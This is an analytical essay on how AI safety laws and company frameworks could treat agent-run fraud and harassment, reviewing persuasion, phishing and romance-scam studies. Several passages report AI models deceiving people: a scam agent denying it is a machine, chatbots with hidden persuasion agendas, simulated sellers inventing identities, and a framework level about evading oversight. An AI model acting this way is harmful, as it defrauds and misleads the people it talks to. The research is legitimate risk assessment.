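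The autonomy condition excludes many cases because it requires the model to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang leader sets an agent to work and then only collects the proceeds, his scheme may well qualify. If he reads the transcripts every evening and decides which victims to press harder, he is supervising the agent, and the scheme probably falls outside the definition even though it takes just as much money. The condition makes sense if legislators were thinking about models that escape human control, but it is a rather odd rule for organised crime, because a competent gang will usually want to monitor its agents.

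The definition also requires a single incident. Under that wording, one operator running ten thousand conversations through the same software could count as one incident or as ten thousand separate thefts. Losses caused by unconnected gangs using the same model would be much harder to describe as one incident, so the definition mostly excludes the pattern that makes fraud expensive.

Money taken from a victim's account should count as lost property under the Act, but a fall in the value of equity does not. If an agent impersonated a chief executive and the company's shares fell by $2 billion, that fall would not count. The Act's exclusion for information that people can readily find elsewhere matters less for fraud, because an agent that deceives someone does more than supply information.

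Little harassment would qualify. A campaign of threats to get money could count as extortion, but defamation and exposing private data are not on the list, and few campaigns against one person could injure more than 50 people.

SB 53 is therefore more useful to supporters as a precedent than as a rule. California's legislators accepted that deception by an AI agent can be a catastrophic risk, which weakens the view that fraud is the wrong kind of harm for a frontier framework. But almost no fraud seen so far would meet the conditions they set. They also let developers decide how to assess the risk. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, so a developer could deal with autonomous theft in a paragraph.

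If an incident met the definition, the developer would have to report it to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Widening the fraud clause would probably take a new law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the Act covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature noted in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. That could matter for fraud sooner than for weapons if scammers need only a fairly good model.

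### New York's version

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold for "critical harm" in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, compared with 50 deaths or the same sum in California. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

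The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It aligns some key definitions with California's, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk says both laws require developers to explain how they set thresholds for "catastrophic risk". A fraud clause on California's terms therefore probably applies in New York too, with the same gaps. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

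California and New York assign these roles to different kinds of agencies, which could matter for fraud. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, whose name suggests that legislators had emergencies in mind. New York has given rulemaking and enforcement powers to its Department of Financial Services, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A financial regulator is more likely to recognize payment fraud and ask developers about it. It is much less certain whether the department could require them to test for fraud that falls short of a catastrophe.

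### Where a fraud threshold could lie

Critics of a fraud domain can object that any threshold would look arbitrary. Whether a novice can make a nerve agent with a model's help is a yes-or-no question, but deception improves gradually, and each improvement might let scammers take a little more money.

The thresholds developers already use are more arbitrary than this objection implies. Nothing special happens when a model solves 75% of Meta's simple hacking challenges. According to METR, the AI company xAI will deploy a model if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but one in thirty would have been just as defensible. Developers pick such numbers because they can test for them and because the numbers are somewhere near the danger they fear. Weapons, unlike fraud, could lead to an outcome so bad that a roughly placed threshold is clearly better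 than none.

A threshold for fraud could be modelled on an existing one for hacking. Magic, a company that builds coding models, counts a model as dangerous if it makes certain kinds of hacking at least ten times cheaper for an expert. Meta's fraud scenario also uses cost as a criterion, but without a number. Supporters could combine the two and set the threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of each successful deception. The fall would have to come from an agent that runs the scam from first contact to payment with hardly any human direction.

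Cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's attempts cost a hundredth as much as a human scammer's and succeed a fifth as often. Each success then costs a twentieth as much, and the model crosses the threshold despite being much less persuasive than the human. A test of persuasiveness alone would not have flagged it. Cost per success also fits the argument for a fraud domain, which is about labour and doesn't depend on agents being unusually persuasive.

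Testers would need to know what human scams cost. Criminals don't publish their accounts, but the analysis that Meta commissioned suggests that outsiders can estimate the figure. Testers would also need people or simulated victims to try the agent on, and the success rate in a laboratory could be very different from the real one. If agents were fifty times cheaper than human scammers, an error of a factor of two or three in either figure would be tolerable, but it would make the result useless if agents were close to the threshold.

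The choice of baseline is harder. Every capable model will eventually beat an unaided human gang, so using that baseline brings back the worry about diluted thresholds, while comparing with the best open-weight model allows risk creep. Supporters' best answer is probably to use both baselines for different decisions. A tenfold fall from the human baseline would require the developer to have safeguards against fraud, such as monitoring across accounts. Only a large further fall, compared with what scammers can already get, would justify delaying a release.

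No such calculation works for harassment, because the messages themselves do the harm and a harasser has no success rate in the ordinary sense. Supporters could instead measure how many chosen people one operator could harass for several weeks with an agent doing nearly all the work. This is testable in principle, but neither Meta nor California has anything like it, and setting the threshold at which a developer should act would require judging how much suffering is too much. Supporters who want a single domain for both should admit that the fraud half is much closer to being ready.

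## The case for covering them under manipulation or in a lower tier

A developer could test for agent-run fraud without creating a separate domain for it. Google DeepMind already has two kinds of threshold that could be adapted. One covers harmful manipulation, a general ability as useful to a scammer as to a propagandist, and using it would mean treating the worst fraud as seriously as weapons. The other kind sits below the main thresholds and triggers lighter duties. Using it would rank fraud below weapons but still require tests before a release.

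### Google's harmful manipulation level

The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are called critical capability levels, and each marks the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if its manipulative capabilities are strong enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and be one "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google counts harm as additional if it exceeds what would happen without generative AI.

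*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced this level on 22 September 2025 as part of version 3.0. According to a company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google had developed new tests for it, some with human participants. In a first result two months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than material produced without generative AI, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models did. The model reached neither the critical level nor the alert threshold, which Google sets slightly lower as an early warning.

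Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, kept the definition almost word for word. Google still labels the level "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. The main change is that Google now recommends securing such a model against insiders and well-resourced criminals as well as ordinary thieves. It recommends nothing stronger because harm from manipulation builds up relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI's rule excludes harms that are both slow and remediable. Google seems to make better use of much the same features by treating them as a reason for lighter safeguards.

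### The March 2026 study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the Gemini 3 Pro result. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering finance, public policy and health.

In the finance experiments, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between two invented funds, one safe and one risky. About a third then read cards that favoured one of the funds. The others chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which promoted a fund without disclosing its goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics on half of these people. For the other half, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Everyone then divided the money again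 and decided whether to stake a small bonus on the result. The policy and health experiments worked similarly, with a donation to a campaign group or a trial of a food supplement in place of the investment.

The table gives the share of participants who did each thing, calculated from the study's counts. The rows about changing sides include only people who initially disagreed with the cards or the model.

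| Outcome | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Finance is the closest of the three to investment fraud, and there the model had a large effect on what people believed but a smaller one on what they did with money. The odds of staking the bonus were 1.52 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards. In policy and health, the differences in spending could easily be due to chance. A scammer needs the payment, so the spending results are more relevant than the belief results. But staking a dollar on your own portfolio is very different from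 wiring your savings to a stranger, and the study doesn't show how well a model could persuade people to do that.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal, but it changed about as many minds either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. A developer therefore can't estimate how well a model manipulates by counting its manipulative tactics. Such counts are also hard to automate. The AI judge that Akbulut and colleagues used was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a harder set. Trials with people are more informative, but they cost much more than the fixed prompts that Mai and colleagues used for fraud.

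Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on Americans may be a poor guide to how a scam would affect Indians. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text and left companionship and romance for later work. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

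### A scam that takes modest sums from many people

If an agent persuaded a million people to put $300 each into a fake investment, would the model that made this possible reach Google's critical level?

Scams fit most of the definition. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and a victim who comes to trust a false adviser and pays him has changed both belief and behaviour. An agent that talks to the victim also meets the condition about interactions with the model, though a human scammer reading out an AI-written script might not. Google's framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, but finance was one of the three in the study. A romance scam that ends in a fake investment could arguably count as finance too.

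The difficulty is showing that the harm is severe. The victims lose $300 million in total, though probably few of them are ruined. Google's definition refers to expected harm and, unlike California's, does not require a single incident, so it does not rule out adding the losses together. Google's threat model for Gemini 3 Pro included economic harm to individuals and groups. Akbulut and colleagues studied small harms partly because, they write, low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society. But Google gives no figure for "severe", so it could decide that $300 million is enough or far too little, and either decision would be consistent with its definition.

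Google's baseline supports inclusion because it compares the harm with a world without generative AI. If a gang could not have held a million conversations using human staff, Google would count most of these losses as additional. Google considers the availability of similar models later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. A model could therefore reach the critical level because of fraud and still go on sale without much extra protection.

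Harassment fits the definition of manipulation poorly. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and threats are closer to coercion. Someone who publishes a victim's address may not be trying to change the victim's beliefs. Defamation changes beliefs, but usually those of other people, who may never interact with the model. So a developer that relied on the manipulation level would cover much fraud but leave out most harassment.

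### Two ways into the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's rules for the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. Companies that sign must always assess four "systemic" risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

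The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers. The means include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. Read literally, the definition covers a romance scam run on a large population. It might also cover a CEO scam, if a finance director counts as a high-stakes decision-maker. However, the only consequences the Code mentions are damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, so a company that tested only for political manipulation could say it had followed the text.

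Signatories were still discussing the category's scope in March 2026. Their taskforce considered how to define realistic scenarios involving chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a report from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. A fraud scenario could be added at this stage without any change to the Code.

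The Code could also cover fraud through its requirement that companies identify other risks. Besides assessing the four named risks, each company must list further risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to "economic security" and privacy, as well as illegal content and intimate images shared without consent. Fraud clearly belongs on each company's list, and so do some forms of harassment.

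But the company then has to decide which of the listed risks are systemic. Under the Code, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning roughly those of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Speed and irreversibility are only contributing characteristics, so the slowness of romance scams doesn't rule them out. The capabilities condition is harder for fraud to meet. If a gang could run a scam equally well on an older open-weight model, a company could reasonably decide that the risk isn't specific to frontier models and drop it from the list.

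The Code can therefore cover fraud either as manipulation or as a risk that a company identifies itself, but it doesn't guarantee that fraud will be covered. The requirements are stricter for manipulation because it is a named risk. For each named risk, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. For a risk it identifies itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In both cases, it must not put the model on the market until it judges the risk acceptable.

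The Commission's AI Office could push companies towards including fraud without rewriting anything, because signatories must consider relevant information the office sends them, as well as what they learn from monitoring released models. At a taskforce meeting in July 2026, the office presented ways for companies to use such monitoring in their risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A company that kept finding scammers among its users would have trouble explaining why it had left fraud off its list of risks.

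### Tracked capability levels

Google added a lower tier in version 3.1. A tracked capability level marks the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. Google has defined two:

- **Weapons:** the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do significant harm.
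- **Stealth and situational awareness:** the model can learn enough about its own situation, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control.

Reaching a tracked level has real consequences under Google's rules, though fewer than reaching a critical one. The table compares them for misuse risks.

| Duty | Tracked level | Critical level |
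|---|---|---|
| Test for the capability | Yes | Yes |
| Set an earlier alert threshold | No | Yes |
| Develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk | Yes, in proportion | Yes |
| Get internal approval before outside release | Yes | Yes |
| Write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | No | Yes |
| Recommended level of security against theft | None stated | Level 2+ |
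| Tell governments about a serious unmitigated risk | No commitment | Google aims to |

The safeguards may include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, closing accounts and verifying users. All of these would help against scammers.

Google doesn't explain why it chose only these two levels, though it says it may add others as its threat modelling develops. Flynn and colleagues say only that the new levels will help Google spot less extreme risks sooner. Google most likely started where it already had suitable tests. For a time, it had been unable to rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level for weapons. It also had tests for stealth and situational awareness from a separate approach to misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Version 3.1 merged that approach with research automation. Google called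 research on manipulation "nascent". None of this suggests that Google considered a level for fraud and rejected it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, welcomes the new tier because it lets Google manage risks before they become severe, and recommends that other companies consider something similar. The reviewer notes that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain how the two differ in practice.

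### What a tracked level for fraud could say

Google could base a fraud level on the weapons level. It might apply when a model lets offenders with low to medium resources run a whole scam with hardly any human direction, resulting in a material risk of significant but not severe losses. For reference scenarios, Google could use the romance and CEO scams that Mai and colleagues wrote, but it would need to add payments because their test covered only text.

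Google would also have to define "significant", or the level would have the same defect as the weapons level. It could choose a yearly total for the extra losses caused by all offenders using the model, perhaps $100 million, and a much higher total for "severe". Setting some numbers matters more than which ones Google picks, because outsiders could then dispute them. Before release, a developer would have to estimate the yearly total from the model's test results and the cost of running it.

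For harassment, the lower-tier level could use the measure suggested for a separate domain, the number of people one operator could pursue. The lower tier has an advantage over the manipulation level because Google defines the tier in terms of harm in general, not money or changed beliefs, so threats and exposure of private data would fit.

The lower tier also addresses much of the worry about dilution. Google gives the two tiers different names and duties, so even if every leading model reached the fraud level, staff would have no reason to take the critical level for biology less seriously. The lower tier helps less with the problem of scarce effort, because someone still has to design the tests and review the results.

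### Payments, accounts and other logistics

The March 2026 study tested persuasion but not the other work in a scam, such as opening accounts and moving money. A model that is unremarkable at manipulation could still transform fraud by doing that other work cheaply, much as Meta's scam analysis suggested.

Supporters of the manipulation approach can reply that the test is only a first version. King writes that Google will next study audio, video, images and agentic capabilities. Under the framework, assessing risks already requires testing abilities such as tool use, and testers should try to give the model the kinds of aids real users would add. Google could therefore repeat the finance experiment with an agent that has a simulated bank, a set of accounts and several weeks to work.

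That would improve the test, but it wouldn't fix the definition. The critical level requires the model's *manipulative* capabilities to be sufficient for the harm. If two models are equally persuasive but only one can manage ten thousand accounts, that one is far more useful to a gang, even though their manipulative capabilities are the same. Google could broaden the definition to cover the difference, but it would then be testing for fraud and calling it manipulation.

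A tracked level for fraud avoids this problem because it can cover the whole operation. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, broke each into seven phases, and asked experts what each phase cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. It could apply the same method to a few well-documented scams. The logistics objection is therefore a good reason to prefer the lower tier to the manipulation level, but it doesn't count against the middle position as a whole.

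### Whether a lower tier would change anything

The other objection is that a company could use a lower tier for risks it doesn't intend to act on. OpenAI's old medium level covered typical scams but never delayed a release, and the company eventually deleted it on the grounds that it had no operational role. A tracked level for fraud might likewise change nothing except to add a paragraph to each safety report.

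Unlike OpenAI's medium level, Google's tier has a rule that can delay a release. A model that reaches a tracked level for misuse can't go to outside users until the responsible body inside Google finds the remaining risk acceptable. The tier also produces some public evidence, since Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a separate section assessing the tracked level for weapons.

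The value of a fraud level depends on who makes the decision. The GovAI reviewer points out that Google doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree, and that its framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google can also consider what other companies' models can do, and can publish a model's weights if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Under these rules, a fraud level might not change anything, particularly when a competitor has already released a similar model.

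Google could reduce this danger by attaching a fixed duty to the level. For a model on its own servers, the duty could be to have account-level scam detection in place before release and to publish the results afterwards. Nobody would have to decide that fraud is catastrophic, and outsiders could check whether Google had done it. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model in this way, so Google would have to settle the question before publishing the weights.

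## Whether AI agents deceive victims better than human scammers do

The closest anyone has come to a direct comparison is a week-long trial in which 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two strangers, one human and one an AI agent. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the volunteers did what the agent eventually asked, while 18% did what the human asked. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI and social engineering, calls these figures "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators". The trial supports a narrower claim, because the human operators were university employees and the request was to install a harmless app.

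### How scam compounds divide the work

Before running the trial, Gressel and colleagues studied the human work that the agent would have to replace. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them after traffickers brought them there. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and for safety they took notes instead of recording.

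The insiders described a romance scam in three stages. Junior staff send many opening messages and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They then talk to the remaining targets every day for weeks or months. Once a victim trusts them, they hand the victim to a senior specialist, who gets the money through a fake investment platform. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, managed the staff or ran the technology. The percentages come from that division alone, but insiders consistently described the same handover to specialists.

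An agent could therefore take over most of the work without asking for a payment. It would also replace people who follow a script. One trafficked worker recalled that "we just had to copy and paste", though the worker had also received long training in how to manipulate people emotionally. The senior specialists have to improvise when a victim hesitates, and compounds assign this only to their most skilled staff.

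All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said staff used ChatGPT every day to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious experiments, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. None reported an agent handling the whole trust-building stage alone.

A gang deciding whether to switch to agents would compare them with staff who already use chatbots and probably write better messages as a result. If agents are more persuasive than unaided people, the gang would gain less persuasiveness from switching than that difference.

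### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and related networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22 people from 12 countries. Each participant chatted with two partners on WhatsApp, using only text, for at least 15 minutes a day per partner over seven days. Participants believed that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online.

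The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are old models by late 2026. It wrote short messages, waited before answering, kept summaries of earlier days and sometimes restarted a conversation that had lapsed. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both the agent and the human partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from scam playbooks, but offered friendship instead of romance.

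At the end, participants filled in three standard questionnaires about each partner: one on emotional trust and perceived reliability, one on trust in online communication, and one on how connected they felt during a conversation. The agent's average score was higher, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection. The agent also scored higher on reliability and online trust, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one participant called its company "almost addictive".

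On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install an app. The percentages amount to about ten people who agreed when the agent asked and four who agreed when the human did. Since everyone had both partners, the strength of this result depends on how much the two groups overlap. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the agent, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If just one of them refused the agent, it gives p = 0.07, which most researchers would not call significant. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the agent recommended a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred the tool. The finding about compliance is therefore much weaker than the finding about trust, although writers usually quote the one about compliance.

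It is harder to say how real scammers would have done. Gressel and colleagues point out that their staff lacked months of practice and the desperation of forced labour, so the staff's performance probably understates what a syndicate can do. However, a worker in a compound manages dozens of conversations at once and may well be less attentive than a university employee with time set aside for the task. Nobody has measured the effect of either difference.

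A few participants wondered during the week whether the agent was a machine, but nearly all accepted its denials. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It is also much easier to choose between two partners when one is certainly an AI than to suspect a new friend unprompted. Whatever participants had noticed, they still trusted the agent more.

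### What a harmless request can stand for

The university's ethics board allowed the deception on condition that the risk stayed close to that of ordinary online messaging. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, banned links and media, set up alerts for worrying words, and read the chats twice a day. They had rules for stopping a conversation and referring someone to a counsellor. Nobody came to harm, and afterwards the researchers explained everything to the participants and let them delete their data.

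The app was a reasonable choice within those limits. Scammers ask their victims to install a fake investment platform, so the request resembled the first step of the last stage and tested whether people would act on a suggestion from someone they knew only through messages.

But installing a free app takes a minute and can be undone. A scam victim has to deposit money, then deposit more after seeing invented profits, and perhaps ignore a relative or a bank employee who objects. Someone might install an app for a friendly stranger but never consider depositing money. The participants had also agreed to talk every day in return for a small payment, whereas most people who receive a scammer's opening message can ignore it. The trial therefore tested the daily conversation in the middle of a romance scam fairly well, but it hardly tested whether people would reply to the first message or hand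 over money.

Some researchers avoid these problems by replacing the victim with a model. *Game of Phones* (2026), a study of phone scams, simulated conversations so as not to deceive potential victims. The researchers expected tactics that worked in their simulation to fail on real people, who react to psychological pressure rather than calculate payoffs.

The largest recent simulation has the same weakness. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a study from the security company F-Secure, Squire (2026) had ten current models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). But the buyer was always another copy of the same model, told to want the furniture, and it knew it was in a simulation. Squire warns against comparing the rate with real people's behaviour. Buyers who wanted to know the seller's identity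 paid in only 21% of the conversations where the seller attempted the scam, and the most willing sellers persuaded them by inventing a name or telephone number.

Squire's results are more useful on whether models will cooperate, which a gang can take for granted with its human staff. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, and one refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which defeated the scam. In 133 conversations the seller recognised the scam and took the money anyway. An agent can deceive people only if its underlying model cooperates, but a scammer could easily find a model that does.

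### Phishing and voice agents

Researchers can test brief deceptions on people more freely than long ones, because a brief deception can end with a click or a phone call. Two trials from 2024 shaped the early debate. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 volunteers who expected targeted marketing. AI-written emails got 54% of their recipients to click a link, the same share as emails by human experts, while ordinary spam got 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, and the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had a voice agent telephone 240 people who were playing employees of an invented company. The agent got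 52% of them to reveal made-up confidential information, including 77% of those who had received no warning and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. The trial had no human callers, so it showed that a voice agent could work but not whether it worked better than a person.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested automated, personalised phishing on about 7,700 people, far more than in the earlier email studies. According to Fame Systems' summary of the research, *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), they were employees of a German university, and personalisation nearly tripled the success rate. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided that tailored messages work on people going about their jobs. However, the study compares personalised messages with generic ones, so the small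 2024 trial is still the more direct comparison with human experts.

Success rates also vary widely with the audience and the message. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 12 of the 108 older volunteers who were sent AI-written emails clicked (11%). The emails came from common templates, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email. Comparing this rate with the 54% in another trial therefore reveals little about whether AI is getting better or worse at deception. Clicking a link or installing an app is also weak evidence that someone would go on to pay.

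### Why two persuasion experiments disagree

The best evidence on real payments comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected donations for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

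People who talked to an experienced professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, while those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The model persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did. With 2,888 participants, this is much stronger evidence than the app request in the romance trial.

A field experiment published in November 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a basic income of $1,500 a month had moved about one percentage point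 in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points in another group, which had first used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. But the estimated effect was small even among people who did hear the argument. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a discussion of the subject itself. The remarks typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion.

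Both experiments show that a model can be very persuasive once it has someone's attention. They differ in how the model gets that attention, which is the main way to judge which experiment is closer to a scam.

| | Hidden political persuasion | Fundraising conversation | Romance scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers the conversation | The user | The persuader | The scammer |
| What the person doesn't know | That the assistant has an agenda | Whether the partner is human | Who the partner is and what they want |
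| How long it lasts | Eight weeks | About ten minutes | Weeks or months |
| What the persuader wants | A change of opinion | Up to £1 for a known charity | As much money as possible |

The fundraising experiment is closer to a real scam in the most important respect. A scammer builds a relationship in order to bring up an investment and can keep returning to it, rather than waiting for the subject to come up during an unrelated task. The weak result in the political experiment is therefore poor evidence that covert deception by an agent would fail.

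But fundraising also differs from a scam in that the participants knew and could trust the charity that would get their money, while a scammer has to make a false destination believable. The political experiment also gives reason to be cautious about rates measured on paid volunteers, since people outside a study can decline to talk at all. Even the restrained chatbot in that experiment made users slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to continue using it.

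In a separate experiment on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write messages of human length at human speed, and the models' lead over elite debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Without these limits, the models had averaged 294 words per reply, delivered in under a second, and the number of factual claims in a conversation correlated closely with how persuasive it was. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

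That advantage would suit a fake investment adviser, who can plausibly send a page of figures. It would help less for someone pretending to be a lonely engineer, because an instant 300-word reply would give the pretence away. Yet the agent in the romance trial sent delayed messages of 10 to 30 words and won more trust than the humans it was compared with. Participants described it as kind and a good listener, so its advantage probably came from patience and constant attention. If so, agents may have two separate strengths, each suited to different scams.

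### From trust to money

Winning people's trust does not always change what they do with their money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. They gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences could all be due to chance.

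Neither adviser had instructions to push for a particular amount, so the experiment does not show that an agent would fail to get money if it tried. It does show that a high score on a trust questionnaire does not mean a person will pay. Google's finance experiment also suggests this, because a model changed people's preferred investment more readily than their willingness to stake money.

The fundraising result is the best counter-evidence, since the model openly asked for money and raised more than professionals did. But participants could lose at most £1, which came from a bonus the researchers had just given them. Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect of the conversation. That result matters less for romance scams, because a scammer would have written to the victim every day in between.

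The trials make it likely that an agent can win a stranger's trust over a week at least as well as a briefly trained person. In short text conversations, a model can beat professionals at getting people to donate pennies to charity. No trial has shown an agent persuading someone to hand over savings, or matching the specialists who do this in scam compounds. An ethics board would be very unlikely to allow such a trial, so better evidence would have to come from real cases, such as chat logs that police seize or bank records that investigators can match to an agent's conversations.

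A gang can benefit from AI agents before anyone has evidence that they deceive victims better than human scammers do. It can give the agents the junior staff's work and leave the last stage to a human specialist. That would still count as agent-run fraud, but a threshold that applied only when an agent ran the whole scam, from first contact to payment, would miss it.

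## What agent-run scams cost, and whether they need a frontier model

Whether a gang gains from using agents depends on their cost as well as their persuasiveness. Pursuing someone is profitable when *p* × *G* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the person will pay, *G* is the average take from someone who does, and *c* is the cost of pursuing one target. Suppose victims lose $2,000 each on average. If pursuing a target takes $100 of staff time, 5% of targets have to pay for the gang to break even. If an agent does the same work for $10, only 0.5% have to pay.

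### Why scammers filter their targets

Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that it helps a scammer to send far-fetched emails about West African riches, which most people find comical. Every reply means a lot of work for him, so he wants to hear only from people gullible enough to go on and pay.

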